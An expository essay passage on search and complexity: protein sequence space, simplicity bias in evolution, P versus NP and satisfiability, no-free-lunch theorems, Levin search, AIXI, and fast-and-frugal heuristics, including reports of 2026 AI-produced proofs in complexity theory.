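Dryden and colleagues count chains of 100 amino acids of three kinds as fully explored, although their own upper limit on the number of trials is too low by a factor of 13,000. *Percolation in protein sequence space* compares the same 10^43 trials with the 10^400 possible sequences of a medium-sized protein and calls the explored part infinitesimal. The two papers disagree about how many of the differences between sequences matter.

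The answer probably depends on the protein's function. If one random protein in 10^11 binds ATP, even 4 × 10^18 random trials would produce about 40 million ATP binders, so life has had ample opportunity to find simple binders like these. A reduced alphabet helps much less in finding an enzyme that depends on the exact placement of many amino acids, and nobody has measured how much.

Dryden's team goes further and concludes that chance plays no role at this level, so evolution would arrive at similar proteins if it started again. This would not follow even if life had tried every sequence, because a protein that appeared once, in a bacterium with no use for it, would probably have disappeared with that bacterium. A lineage today can evolve that protein only if it can be reached from the proteins the lineage already has.

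### Simple shapes turn up more often

Counting sequences also leaves out how readily mutations produce each structure. Johnston, Dingle and colleagues argue in *Symmetry and simplicity spontaneously emerge from the algorithmic nature of evolution* (2022) that random variation strongly favours simple structures. The idea comes from algorithmic information theory, which measures the complexity of an object by the length of the shortest program that produces it.

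A monkey typing zeros and ones at random has a 1 in 2^1000 chance of typing a particular string of 1,000 digits. If what it types is instead run as a computer program, and a 100-digit program prints that string, the chance of getting the string rises to at least 1 in 2^100. Strings with a regular pattern have short programs, so they turn up far more often this way than strings without a pattern. Genes resemble these programs because they specify how to build a structure rather than list each part.

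The theory puts an upper limit on the probability *P*(*x*) that a random genetic sequence produces the structure *x*:

*P*(*x*) ≤ 2^(−*aC*(*x*) − *b*)

*C*(*x*) is an estimate of the structure's complexity in bits, and *a* and *b* are constants for a given system. If *a* is 1 and *b* is 0, a 20-bit structure has a probability of at most one in a million, and a 40-bit structure at most one in a trillion. This is only an upper limit, so some simple structures may also be rare.

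Symmetry is one kind of simplicity. If specifying one binding site takes ten bits, a symmetric ring of six copies of a protein needs only ten bits because it uses the same site six times, while an irregular cluster with six different sites needs sixty. *Bias in the arrival of variation can dominate over natural selection* offers this kind of explanation for why so many protein complexes are symmetric. It found the same bias in Dawkins's biomorphs, the branching figures that his computer program grows from a few numerical "genes".

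The bias can matter more than fitness. Suppose a population produces a million mutants per generation. One in a thousand has a simple, useful shape, and one in a billion has a complicated shape that is even more useful. The simple shape appears about a thousand times in every generation and the complicated one about once in a thousand generations, so the simple shape has usually spread long before selection can compare the two. This is a search bias in the generator, and looking only at the survivors would not reveal it. Symmetric structures may also be sturdier, in which case selection would favour them as well. According to the biomorph paper, clear evidence will be harder to find for whole bodies than for molecules, where researchers have far more data.

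### Peaks that take too long to reach

Biologists often picture evolution as a walk across a *fitness landscape*, in which neighbouring points differ by one mutation and height represents reproductive success. A population on a low peak may be unable to reach a higher one if all the forms in between do worse. Some lineages have got around this by taking in a working system that evolved elsewhere. *Search Without a Searcher*, an online essay, gives the example of *Paulinella*, a group of amoebae that acquired a photosynthetic bacterium about a hundred million years ago. In the word game, such a merger would be like moving between two distant words in a single step.

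Artem Kaznatcheev showed in *Computational complexity as an ultimate constraint on evolution* (2019) that a population may fail to reach a fitness peak even when there is no valley in the way. With 100 genes that each have two variants, any peak is at most 100 mutations away, but there are 2^100 combinations, and an uphill path can pass through an enormous number of them. On some landscapes with a single peak, a population that adopts one beneficial mutation at a time needs a number of steps that grows exponentially with the number of genes. Nothing about a beneficial mutation indicates whether it is on a short route or a long one.

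He also proved the stronger result that, on some landscapes with many peaks, no evolutionary process can find even a local peak in polynomial time, provided that a standard conjecture in complexity theory holds. A population on such a landscape could keep improving for as long as life lasts without reaching a local peak. The proofs show that hard landscapes exist mathematically, but researchers don't yet know how many real organisms live on them.

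### How much better than chance?

Single cells and tissues also solve problems within one lifetime, some of which their ancestors may never have faced. Chis-Ciure and Levin (2025), in *Cognition All the Way Down 2.0*, propose to measure intelligence in all such systems by how much search they save:

*K* = log₁₀(cost of a random walk / cost of the system's own path)

A system with *K* = 0 does no better than a random walk, and one with *K* = 3 reaches its goal using a thousandth of the resources. To calculate *K*, a researcher must specify the possible states, the moves between them, the moves that physics forbids, how to score a state, and how far ahead the system can look. The first two come from Newell and Simon's work on problem solving. The random walk must have the same states and moves as the system, and each move must use the same resources.

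One of Chis-Ciure and Levin's examples is the amoeba *Dictyostelium*, which crawls towards a chemical signal. The food is 100 micrometres away, about ten times the length of the cell. Without the signal, the cell wanders at random and covers an area of 30 to 40 square micrometres a minute. Dividing the square of the distance by this rate gives a journey time of 15,000 to 20,000 seconds. They put the directed journey at about 100 seconds, so the amoeba is 150 to 200 times faster with the signal than by wandering at random, and *K* is about 2.2.

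Both times are uncertain. The paper also reports that the cell pushes out a protrusion of about 3 micrometres roughly every 15 seconds. If the cell advances that far each time, the directed journey takes 500 seconds and *K* drops to about 1.5. Chis-Ciure and Levin note that a common alternative formula would halve the random time, which would lower *K* by 0.3.

The size of the dish makes a bigger difference. Their formula estimates how long a wandering cell takes to get 100 micrometres away in any direction, but the food lies in only one. If a patch of food 20 micrometres wide sits in the middle of a round dish 2 millimetres across, and the cell starts 100 micrometres from the centre, a random walker takes about 23 days on average to find the patch, because it spends most of its time elsewhere in the dish. With the directed journey still at 100 seconds, *K* becomes 4.3, and in a dish ten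 times as wide it would be 6.3, although the amoeba behaves the same way in all three cases.

In their other example, planarian flatworms lose their heads when researchers put them in barium chloride solution, and within 37 days they grow new heads that tolerate it. The worms have no known history of exposure to barium. The tolerance disappears after a month in fresh water, so it does not come from a permanent genetic change. About 2,700 gene transcripts are present at higher or lower levels in the new heads than in normal ones.

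For the random baseline, Chis-Ciure and Levin suppose that the worm has to change the right ten of these 2,700, which gives 5.6 × 10^27 combinations. They assume that each of 100,000 stem cells tries a new combination every 30 hours. Trying every combination would take about 6 × 10^27 seconds, compared with the worm's 3.2 million, so *K* is 21, which they call a conservative minimum. In the table, the worm's time stays at 37 days and only the assumptions about the random search change.

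| Assumption about the random search | *K* |
|---|---|
| One combination of 10 genes works | 21 |
| One combination of 5 genes works | 9 |
| One combination of 20 genes works | 44 |
| One in 10^11 combinations works, as with ATP binding | 4.5 |
| Each gene gives a sign when changed on its own | −1.5 |

In the last row, the stem cells could test all 2,700 genes within one 30-hour cycle, and the worm would be about thirty times slower than the random search. Nobody knows which row is closest to the truth, because the experiment compared gene activity in finished heads and did not record what the cells tried beforehand. The number of genes that matter is also uncertain. Pezzulo and Levin (2026), in *Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine Intelligence*, say the worms identify "just a handful" of genes, while the baseline draws on 2,700.

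Chis-Ciure and Levin accept that *K* is only as reliable as its baseline, and they see it as a merit that researchers have to state their assumptions. *K* can still be useful for comparing two cells in the same dish, because the random time is the same for both and cancels out. But the difference between an amoeba's 2 and a flatworm's 21 mostly reflects the different assumptions behind the two numbers.

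### Does a search need a searcher?

The protein in Zwanzig's model takes 2.6 × 10^36 seconds to reach the correct shape without an energy bias, and about one second with a bias of 2 *kT*. Its *K* is therefore about 36, well above the flatworm's. Chis-Ciure and Levin might accept this, since they suspect that cognition begins below the level of the cell. But if *K* measures intelligence, a stone rolling down a hill has some too, because it reaches the bottom much sooner than a random walk would.

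*Search Without a Searcher* proposes a stricter requirement. A search must evaluate the alternatives it explores, and the results must affect what it explores next, but it needs no mind or plan. An ant colony meets this condition, although no ant has a map. Ants that find food lay scent trails, other ants follow the trails, and those on poor routes fade as ants move elsewhere. A river does not meet it, because although earlier water cuts the channel that later water follows, the river does not compare routes by their results. Natural selection qualifies in a minimal sense, because variants that leave more offspring supply more of the starting points for new variation.

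Folding proteins are harder to classify. Correct bonds last longer than incorrect ones, so the chain keeps some of the correct ones, and each new shape starts from the last. But the rates at which bonds change don't depend on what happened before, so the chain never gets better at finding its shape, and in that respect it is closer to the river. One can still describe its possible shapes as a search space and calculate how long folding takes, as Zwanzig and his co-authors did, without treating the chain as intelligent.

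Tissues would give better evidence of intelligence if they reached the same result by different means when the usual way failed. Pezzulo and Levin describe such a case in newts. A newt's kidney tubule normally has eight to ten cells around its central channel. When researchers produce newts with larger cells, fewer cells make a tubule of the same size. When the cells are enormous, a single cell bends around itself to form the channel, which requires a different mechanism from joining several cells together. This result does not depend on a random baseline, but it does not show whether the cell tried anything else first or whether a cell of that size in that position simply bends.

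## Why no general shortcut is expected, from 1971

A protein can fold quickly, and a lock that clicks can be opened quickly, because each part gives a sign when it is right. A general shortcut would quickly solve every problem whose solutions are easy to check, with or without such signs. In 1971 the computer scientist Stephen Cook showed that this shortcut exists if and only if there is a fast way to solve one particular logic puzzle. Most researchers believe there is no fast way, but nobody has proved it.

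### The guest list

The puzzle is called *satisfiability*. The Estonian commentator Port explains it in *OpenAI tehisaru kummutas eksponentsiaalse aja hüpoteesi* with a party whose guests all have conditions for coming. Miss Sofia, for instance, will come only if the host also invites Mr Walter and leaves out his brother Viktor. The host wants to know whether any guest list meets everyone's conditions. Ten possible guests allow 1,024 lists, and 266 allow more lists than there are atoms in the known universe.

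In logical form, each guest is represented by a *variable* that is true if the guest is invited and false if not. Each condition becomes one or more *clauses*, and a clause holds if at least one of its alternatives does. Sofia's condition gives two clauses, "not Sofia, or Walter" and "not Sofia, or not Viktor". The clauses together make up a formula, which is satisfied if every variable is set to true or false so that all the clauses hold. In the version called *3-SAT*, every clause has three alternatives.

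The host can check a finished list by reading through the conditions once. *NP* is the class of yes-or-no problems, like this one, where a program can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. *P* is the class of yes-or-no problems that a program can solve in polynomial time. Every problem in P is in NP, and the P versus NP question is whether the two classes are the same.

The driver's question "is there a round of at most 100 miles?" is in NP, because she can check a proposed round by adding up its miles. If she had a fast way to answer the question for any limit, she could also quickly find the length of the shortest round. Suppose she knows that length is a whole number between 1 and 1,024. She asks about 512 miles, then about 256 or 768 depending on the answer, and after ten questions she has the length. A fast method that worked at every aspiration level would therefore also be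 a fast way to find the best, so satisficing saves work only if the level is not too demanding.

### What Cook and Levin showed

Cook proved that every problem in NP can be rewritten as a satisfiability problem. His construction turns the program that checks solutions into a formula.

1. Suppose the checking program takes at most 1,000 steps on a simple computer that reads or writes one memory cell per step. It then uses at most 1,000 cells.
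2. Draw a table with a row for each step and a column for each cell. It has a million entries, and a few true-or-false variables can record what each one contains.
3. Add clauses that put the problem in the top row but leave the proposed solution open. Further clauses require each row to follow from the one above and the last row to contain the verdict "accepted". Each entry depends on only a few entries in the row above, so these clauses are short.
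4. Any assignment that satisfies the formula is a complete record of the program accepting some solution. If the problem has no solution, no assignment satisfies the formula.

If the checker runs in polynomial time, the table has polynomial size and a computer can write out the formula quickly. A fast method for satisfiability would therefore solve every problem in NP quickly. Computer scientists call a problem *NP-complete* if it is in NP and every other problem in NP translates into it in this way. They call a problem *NP-hard* if a fast method for it would solve every problem in NP quickly, whether or not the problem is in NP.

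Leonid Levin found NP-complete problems independently in the Soviet Union and published his result in 1973. By then Richard Karp had shown that 21 well-known problems were NP-complete, and researchers have since added thousands more, including some in timetabling and packing. A fast method for any one of them would give a fast method for all the others.

These links are the best reason to expect no general shortcut. People in many fields have spent decades looking for fast methods for their own NP-complete problems, and a fast method for any one of them would have provided fast methods for all. No one has found one, which is evidence against a shortcut but not a proof. Quanta Magazine's *Complexity Theory's 50-Year Journey to the Limits of Knowledge* (2023) quotes the complexity theorist Michael Sipser as saying there is "no road map" for finding a proof.

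Some problems turn out to be easier than they looked. MIT Technology Review's *The 50-year-old problem that eludes theoretical computer science* (2021) gives the example of testing whether a number is prime, which researchers had placed in NP by the mid-1970s but did not place in P until 2002. But nobody had shown that prime testing was NP-complete, so the 2002 result gave no fast method for other problems.

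### Two claims from the autumn of 2026

P versus NP was still open at the end of November 2026, when Ya Libnan's *AI's assault on the impossible* (2026) reviewed recent mathematics. By then, AI companies had announced results on two related questions.

The *exponential time hypothesis*, which Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed in 1999, holds that the worst-case time for 3-SAT must grow exponentially with the number of variables *n*. This is stronger than the claim that P and NP differ, but it still allows large shortcuts. Researchers already had methods that take about 1.31^*n* steps instead of 2^*n*. For 100 variables, that is roughly 5 × 10^11 steps instead of 10^30. The hypothesis rules out only *subexponential* growth, such as 2^√*n*, which grows more slowly than any exponential but faster than any polynomial.

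The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret* reports that on 26 October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that one of their models had disproved the exponential time hypothesis. According to UA.News' *OpenAI presents three claimed scientific results*, OpenAI's method takes subexponential time to count all the assignments that satisfy a formula whose clauses have a fixed length. It does not run in polynomial time, so it leaves P versus NP open. Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času* adds that Lean, a program that checks proofs line by line, confirmed a slightly weaker bound that would still refute the hypothesis.

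Impagliazzo, Paturi and Ryan Williams, who had long doubted the hypothesis, are organising a review of the proof. Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial* reports that they warned against treating their involvement as certification. No human had checked the whole proof when it was announced.

Even if the proof is correct, it has little practical effect so far. Geekweek's *Sztuczna inteligencja obaliła słynną hipotezę. Matematycy łapią się za głowy* reports that the new method becomes faster than naive search only at about ten million variables. If naive search means trying every assignment, both methods would need about 2^10,000,000 steps at that size, far more than the roughly 2^399 that the observable universe has had time for.

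The other question, which Leslie Valiant posed in 1979, is a version of P versus NP for arithmetic. It compares two ways of combining the numbers in a square grid. For a grid with *a* and *b* in the top row and *c* and *d* below, the *determinant* is *ad* − *bc* and the *permanent* is *ad* + *bc*. For a 20-by-20 grid, each has 20! products, or about 2.4 × 10^18. The minus signs let a program calculate the determinant in a few thousand steps by combining rows. Nobody knows a comparable shortcut for the permanent, although it contains the same products.

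Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026) reports that on 23 November both companies published proofs that no such shortcut exists. According to РБК-Україна's *Прорив після 47 років пошуків*, Anthropic acknowledged that no mathematician had yet checked its proof, and Varun Kanade of Oxford expects P versus NP to need new approaches. VP ≠ VNP would not imply that P and NP differ, but it suggests that they do. The complexity theorist Scott Aaronson wrote that for the first time he felt a proof that P ≠ NP might not be far off.

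Many ciphers depend on the difficulty of problems such as factoring large numbers, which is in NP but has not been shown to be NP-complete. Someone could therefore find a fast way to factor without settling P versus NP. According to thezvi's *AI #197*, American agencies and several large technology companies urged a rapid move to new encryption in early December 2026, after recent advances in cryptography.

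### Where the hard cases are

NP-completeness concerns how hard the worst cases become as problems grow. A driver cannot use it to predict whether tomorrow's round will be hard to plan, and it does not rule out solving particular large cases, such as finding the optimal tour of 81,998 Korean bars. In checking computer chips, programs routinely solve satisfiability problems with millions of variables, because the formulas are highly structured.

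In the early 1990s researchers looked for hard cases by generating 3-SAT formulas at random. Each clause contains three different variables chosen at random, each with "not" in front of it with probability one half. David Mitchell, Bart Selman and Hector Levesque found in 1992 that the difficulty depends mainly on the number of clauses per variable. When there are few clauses, almost any sensible search soon finds a solution, while many clauses soon lead to contradictions that let a program rule out large parts of the space. Problems are hardest in between, near 4.27 clauses per variable, where about half the formulas have a solution.

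A short calculation roughly explains why there is a threshold. A random assignment makes a clause false only if all three alternatives are false, which happens with probability 1/8. It satisfies all *m* clauses with probability (7/8)^*m*, so a formula with *n* variables has on average 2^*n* × (7/8)^*m* solutions.

| Clauses for 100 variables | Average number of solutions | Constrainedness | Typical case |
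|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 3 × 10^18 | 0.39 | Solvable, and easy |
| 427 | 220,000 | 0.82 | Solvable about half the time, and hardest |
| 519 | 1 | 1.00 | Rarely solvable |
| 800 | 5 × 10^-17 | 1.54 | Unsolvable, and easier to refute |

The average number of solutions falls to one at about 5.19 clauses per variable, well above the real threshold of 4.27. At that threshold, about half of formulas have no solutions, but a minority have so many that they pull up the average. The 4.27 figure comes from experiments and from calculations using methods from statistical physics. "Easier" is relative, because the usual methods still take exponential time to prove that long formulas with a fixed ratio of clauses to variables have no solution, although the exponent gets smaller as the ratio rises.

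Ian Gent, Toby Walsh and two colleagues extended the idea to other kinds of search in 1996. If a type of problem has 2^*N* candidates and an average of *S* solutions, they define its *constrainedness* as

*κ* = 1 − log₂(*S*)/*N*

It is 0 if every candidate is a solution and 1 if there is one solution on average. They found that hard cases cluster near 1 in several problems, including colouring maps and dividing numbers into equal groups. The driver's problem follows the same pattern, and is hard when her limit is close to the length of the shortest round. Many rounds meet a generous limit, and a rough lower bound shows that a very low one is impossible.

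Constrainedness predicts difficulty well only within a family of similar problems. The silent lock and the clicking lock each have a single solution, so both have a *κ* of 1, but the clicking one is far easier to open because its clicks give clues, which are not part of the formula.

### When good enough is as hard as perfect

If the host cannot satisfy everyone, she might try to satisfy most of the conditions. In a 3-SAT formula with 800 clauses and three distinct variables in each, setting each variable by a coin toss satisfies 7/8 of the clauses on average, or 700, so some assignment must satisfy at least 700. A program can find one quickly by setting one variable at a time, each time choosing the value that leaves the higher expected number of satisfied clauses.

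Johan Håstad proved in 1997 that it is NP-hard to guarantee satisfying any fixed fraction of clauses above 7/8, even in formulas whose clauses can all be satisfied at once. If P and NP differ, no polynomial-time method can guarantee satisfying 88% of the clauses in every such formula.

1. Håstad showed how to translate any problem in NP into a list of equations, each requiring an odd number (or an even number) of three variables to be true. If the original answer is yes, some assignment satisfies nearly all the equations. If it is no, no assignment satisfies many more than half.
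2. Each equation becomes four clauses. If an odd number of *X*, *Y* and *Z* must be true, one clause excludes the case where none is true, and three exclude the cases where exactly two are.
3. An assignment that breaks an equation breaks exactly one of its four clauses. If nearly half the equations fail, nearly 1/2 × 1/4 = 1/8 of the clauses fail.

A method that reliably did better than 7/8 could tell the two kinds of list apart, and so solve the original problem. This argument covers formulas in which nearly all the clauses can be true at once. Håstad used a harder argument for formulas in which all of them can be.

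Other problems allow good approximate answers. If a direct road is never longer than a detour, a fast method that Nicos Christofides published in 1976 always finds a round trip at most 1.5 times as long as the shortest. Without that condition, no fast method is expected to guarantee any fixed factor. Someone who wants to know whether the roads between ten towns allow a round trip that visits each town once could give every real road a length of 1 and every missing road a length of 1,000. A trip on real roads has length 10, and any other is at least 1,009 long. A method that always came within a hundred times the shortest length would have to return a trip of length 10 whenever one exists, and would thereby solve an NP-complete problem.

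Lowering the aspiration level makes some searches easy but does not improve the worst case of others. One must know the structure of the problem to tell which will happen.

### Three points and seven problems

All these results assume that the searcher can read the problem, whether it is given as clauses or as a map. In 1997 David Wolpert and William Macready considered a searcher who can learn about a candidate only by evaluating it. They proved that all methods perform equally well when averaged over every possible problem, a result known as the *no free lunch* theorem.

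A space with three points, *A*, *B* and *C*, illustrates this. Each point is worth 0 or 1, which gives eight possible problems. The table leaves out the one problem that contains no 1 and shows how many evaluations two methods need to find a 1 in each of the other seven.

| Values at *A*, *B*, *C* | Order *A*, *B*, *C* | Order *C*, *B*, *A* |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 0, 1, 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 0, 1, 1 | 2 | 1 |
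| 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 3 |
| 1, 0, 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 11 | 11 |

Both average 11/7 evaluations, or about 1.57. Every other order that doesn't repeat a point gives the same average, because whichever point comes first is worth 1 in four of the problems, the second is worth 1 in two of the remaining three, and the third is worth 1 in the last. Choosing the next point based on earlier results would not help either, because if *A* is worth 0, three problems remain, and *B* and *C* are each worth 1 in two of them.

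The general theorem covers any finite space and any finite set of values. If every possible function from points to values is equally likely, the values already seen carry no information about the rest. So any two methods that never revisit a point do equally well on average, by any measure based on the values they find. A method that always moves towards better candidates does no better on average than one that always moves towards worse ones.

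The result depends on weighting all the problems equally. Suppose the searcher knows that she will meet only the problems (0, 0, 1), (0, 1, 1) and (1, 1, 1), in which values never fall from left to right. Starting at *C* then finds a 1 on the first evaluation, while starting at *A* takes two evaluations on average. On the other four problems, starting at *A* is faster, taking 5 evaluations in total compared with 8 for starting at *C*.

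Christopher Schumacher, Michael Vose and Darrell Whitley showed in 2001 that, for a set of equally likely problems, the theorem holds only if the set stays the same no matter how one relabels the points. Of the 255 possible sets of the eight problems above, only 15 meet this condition. With four points, only 31 of 65,535 sets do, and the share keeps shrinking as the space grows.

### A shared preference for simplicity

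Real problems are also far from a uniform sample of all possible problems. The driver's ten stops allow 181,440 rounds, but the 45 distances between pairs of stops determine the length of every round. If she swaps two neighbouring stops, most of the round stays the same, so its length usually changes only a little. In a problem drawn uniformly from all possible ones, the length of each round would be unrelated to the others, and describing the problem would require listing every length.

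Almost all functions lack any pattern that a searcher could use. If a function assigns 0 or 1 to each of a million points, listing its values takes a million bits. There are far fewer short descriptions than functions, so fewer than one function in 10^30 has a description more than 100 bits shorter than the list. An average that weights all functions equally therefore consists almost entirely of functions without a usable pattern.

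Micah Goldblum, Marc Finzi, Keefer Rowan and Andrew Gordon Wilson argued in 2023 that this explains why one general method can succeed on many real problems. They studied learning programs, to which a similar no free lunch theorem applies. They found that neural networks designed for images could compress data from unrelated fields, and that language models were more likely to generate simple sequences even before training, when their internal settings were still random. They concluded that real data and neural networks share a bias toward simplicity. The mutations described in the previous section have a similar bias, since they produce simple shapes more often than complicated ones.

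This is a good answer to anyone who cites the theorem to argue that general-purpose methods cannot work, but it doesn't remove the difficulty that Cook found. A 3-SAT formula with 100 variables and 427 clauses fits in about a kilobyte, yet it determines which of about 10^30 assignments pass. Ciphers that give no sign when a guessed key is almost right also have short descriptions, so a problem can be simple to state and still give no clue about where to search.

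### Running every program at once

Levin's 1973 paper also contained a method that is, in one sense, as fast as any method can be. It applies to problems whose solutions can be checked quickly, and it requires no knowledge of how to solve the problem. It runs every possible computer program, tests what each one produces, and stops at the first solution.

There are infinitely many programs, so the method has to divide its time among them. A program that is *l* bits long gets a share of 1/2^*l*. These shares add up to at most one, as long as no program is the beginning of another. The method can work in rounds, with budgets of 2, 4, 8, 16 steps and so on.

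Suppose a 3-bit program finds and tests a solution in 8 steps. Levin's method gives it an eighth of the steps in each round, so it first has enough time in the 64-step round. The rounds up to and including that one take 2 + 4 + … + 64 = 126 steps. In general, if a program of length *l* solves the problem in *t* steps, Levin's method needs at most a small constant times 2^*l* × *t* steps.

The factor 2^*l* does not depend on the size of the problem. If the best program takes *n*³ steps, Levin's method also takes a number of steps proportional to *n*³. So if P equals NP, Levin's method already finds a satisfying assignment in polynomial time whenever one exists, even if no one knows which program inside it finds the assignment. The method wouldn't stop on a formula that has no satisfying assignment.

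Levin's method would still be useless. For a program of 100 bits, about as long as a dozen typed characters, the slowdown factor is 2^100, or about 10^30. If that program took one second, Levin's method could take 4 × 10^22 years. For a one-kilobyte program, the factor has more than 2,400 digits. This supports a warning from the cryptographer Nicky Mouha, quoted in Ya Libnan, that a proof of P = NP would make almost all cryptography breakable in theory but not necessarily in practice.

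### An agent that considers every possible world

Marcus Hutter extended this approach from single problems to behaviour in general. In 2000 he described an ideal agent called AIXI. In each cycle it chooses an action, then receives an observation and a numerical reward. It does not know the rules of its world, so it considers every program that could have produced its experience so far. A program of length *l* gets a weight of 1/2^*l*, which makes the agent favour simple explanations.

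Suppose only two programs fit what AIXI has seen, one of 10 bits and one of 12. Their weights are in the ratio 4 to 1, or 0.8 and 0.2 after scaling. Action *A* earns 1 if the shorter program is right and nothing otherwise. Action *B* earns 3 if the longer one is right and nothing otherwise. The expected rewards are 0.8 and 0.6, so AIXI picks *A*. The full definition applies the same calculation to all programs and to every sequence of future actions and observations up to a chosen horizon:

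*a*ₖ = arg max Σ … max Σ (*r*ₖ + … + *r*ₘ) Σ 2^(−*l*(*q*))

Here *k* is the current cycle, *m* is the final one, and the *r* terms are rewards. Each "max" ranges over the actions in one cycle, and the sum after it ranges over what the world might return. The last sum covers every program *q* that would produce that whole history in response to those actions.

No computer can carry out AIXI's full calculation. With ten actions and ten possible responses, planning 20 cycles ahead means considering 100^20, or 10^40, different futures. For each future, AIXI must also add up the weights of infinitely many programs. A faster computer could consider more futures, but it still couldn't compute this sum, because no general procedure can determine which programs will produce an output and which will run forever.

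Hutter's time-limited version, AIXItl, is computable. It considers only programs of at most *l* bits that take at most *t* steps per cycle. Each program outputs an estimate of its future reward, and in each cycle AIXItl follows the program with the highest estimate. Because an estimate could be too high, AIXItl accepts only programs for which it has found a proof that their estimates are never too high. It does at least as well as any program within its limits that has such a proof. Each action takes about 2^*l* × *t* steps. With limits of 100 bits and one second, that is again about 10^30 seconds.

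It must also search for the proofs beforehand, and their number grows exponentially with the length allowed. *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics* (Barkeshli, Douglas and Freedman, 2026) gives a deliberately silly example of how quickly provable statements multiply. The example starts with *k* true statements, joins every pair with "and", and repeats this with the results. None of the new statements is worth knowing, but ignoring small factors, the number of statements grows from *k* to *k*², *k*⁴ and *k*⁸. Ten statements become about 10^128 after seven rounds, which is more than the number of operations the universe could have performed.

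Levin's and Hutter's constructions show that a general method with unlimited time needs no expert knowledge of its subject. On this view, knowledge makes a search feasible when time is limited. AIXI also precisely defines the best possible agent, but the definition has a weakness because the length of a program depends on the programming language. Jan Leike and Hutter showed in 2015 that in some languages the shortest explanation could describe a world that forever punishes any departure from the agent's current habits. An AIXI with that starting point would never experiment, so it would never discover its mistake.

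Even an ideal agent has to take risks to learn. It must occasionally retry an action it has given up to find out whether the action has become worthwhile, and it may lose by doing so. No agent, computable or not, is guaranteed to reach a point in every computable world after which it always acts optimally.

In 2011, Joel Veness and colleagues ran an approximation of AIXI on an ordinary computer. They replaced the set of all programs with a restricted class of predictors and examined a random sample of possible futures instead of all of them. Their agent learned several small games, including a simplified version of Pac-Man.

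## How much to think: bounded optimality and rules of thumb, from 1974

Hutter's ideal agent has unlimited time, so it never has to decide when to stop thinking. People and real machines do, and they often save time by using rules of thumb. Since 1974, psychologists have argued over whether these rules mainly cause errors or are well suited to the world. Computer scientists have tried to define how much thinking a limited machine should do.

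### What people made of Dick

Tversky and Kahneman's *Judgment under Uncertainty* studied heuristics mainly through the mistakes they cause. In one experiment, people read short descriptions of men from a group of 100 engineers and lawyers and judged how likely each man was to be an engineer. Some participants believed the group had 70 engineers and 30 lawyers, and others believed the reverse. One of the men was Dick, who was 30, married without children, able, motivated and well liked by his colleagues. None of this bears on his job, so people should have answered 0.7 or 0.3, as they did when they had no description, but both sets of participants answered 0.5.

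Tversky and Kahneman attributed the answer to a heuristic they called representativeness. People judge how likely Dick is to be an engineer by how much he resembles one. He resembles an engineer and a lawyer about equally, and the resemblance doesn't depend on how many of each are in the group.

People who judge by resemblance also overlook sample size. Tversky and Kahneman told 95 students about two hospitals, one with about 45 births a day and one with about 15, and asked which would have more days in a year when over 60% of the babies were boys. Fifty-three students answered "about the same", and the others split evenly between the two hospitals. The small hospital should have about 55 such days and the large one about 25, because percentages vary more in small samples.

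In their abstract, Tversky and Kahneman called such heuristics economical and usually effective, but the errors they cause drew most of the attention. Gigerenzer and his colleagues emphasized the successes. In their view, how good a heuristic is depends on how well it fits the environment in which people use it.

### One good reason

Gigerenzer and Goldstein (1996), in *Reasoning the Fast and Frugal Way*, objected to models in which the mind has unlimited time, knowledge and computing power. They proposed a family of procedures that make each decision using a single reason. The best known is *take-the-best*. To judge which of two cities has more inhabitants, it uses cues such as whether a city is the national capital or has a team in the top football league. The *validity* of a cue is how often the city that has it is the larger one, when only one of the two has it.

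1. If you have heard of only one of the cities, choose that one.
2. If you have heard of both, look up the cue with the highest validity.
3. If only one city has it, choose that city and stop.
4. If both or neither have it, go on to the next most valid cue. If no cue separates the cities, guess.

If neither city is the capital, both have hosted a trade fair, and only the first has a top football team, take-the-best chooses the first city. It doesn't check whether the second has a university, a fast train connection or a large industrial area.

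In 1999 Jean Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Goldstein tested the procedure against *multiple regression*, the standard statistical method that gives each cue its own weight and adds up the weighted cues. They also tested a third method, which simply counted the cues in favour of each option. The tests covered 20 environments, and *Model complexity*, a set of online teaching notes, mentions school dropout rates and fish fertility among them. Each method learned from one part of the data and then predicted the rest.

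| Method | Cues looked up, on average | Correct on the data it learned from | Correct on new data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take-the-best | 2.4 | 75% | 71% |
| Equal weights | 7.7 | 73% | 69% |
| Multiple regression | 7.7 | 77% | 68% |

Regression fitted the old data best but predicted the new data worst. Statisticians explain such results by splitting a method's error into parts. Here, *bias* is how far the method's predictions are off on average, and *variance* is how much they change from one sample of data to another.

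average squared error = bias² + variance + noise

Suppose a flexible method is right on average, but its predictions vary with a standard deviation of 4. Its average squared error, excluding noise that no method could predict, is 4² = 16. A simple method whose predictions average 2 too low, with a standard deviation of 1, has an error of 2² + 1² = 5. Ten times as much data would cut both variances to a tenth. The flexible method's error would then be 1.6 and the simple one's 4.1, because more data doesn't reduce bias.

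Regression estimates nearly eight weights, often from a few dozen cases, so it fits some of the chance patterns in those cases. That explains why its accuracy drops nine percentage points on new data, while take-the-best's drops four. The formula applies to numerical predictions. The arithmetic is more complicated for choices between two options, but the same trade-off occurs.

Ignoring cues also reduces accuracy very little in some environments. If the right weights for four cues are 8, 4, 2 and 1, each cue outweighs all the later ones combined, and take-the-best makes the same choices as the full weighted sum. With three cues weighted 3, 2 and 2, the last two together should sometimes overrule the first, but under take-the-best they never do.

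Paula Parpart, Matt Jones and Bradley Love reported in 2018 that the best predictors in such contests lay between the two extremes, giving weaker cues less weight without ignoring them. Someone who could weigh every cue cautiously and without effort would therefore do better than take-the-best. The argument for stopping at one reason depends on both its accuracy and the effort it saves.

### When knowing less helps

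The first step of take-the-best can produce a *less-is-more effect*, in which a person with less knowledge makes better judgments. Suppose someone recognises 50 of 100 cities. In about half of all pairs, she recognises only one city, picks it and is right 80% of the time. In about a quarter, she recognises both, relies on what else she knows and is right 60% of the time. In the remaining quarter, she recognises neither and guesses. Overall, she gets 68% right. Someone who recognises all 100 cities can never use recognition, so she gets only 60% right.

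The effect occurs only when recognition is a better guide than further knowledge. If further knowledge were also right 80% of the time, the person who recognises every city would score 80% and the other only 73%.

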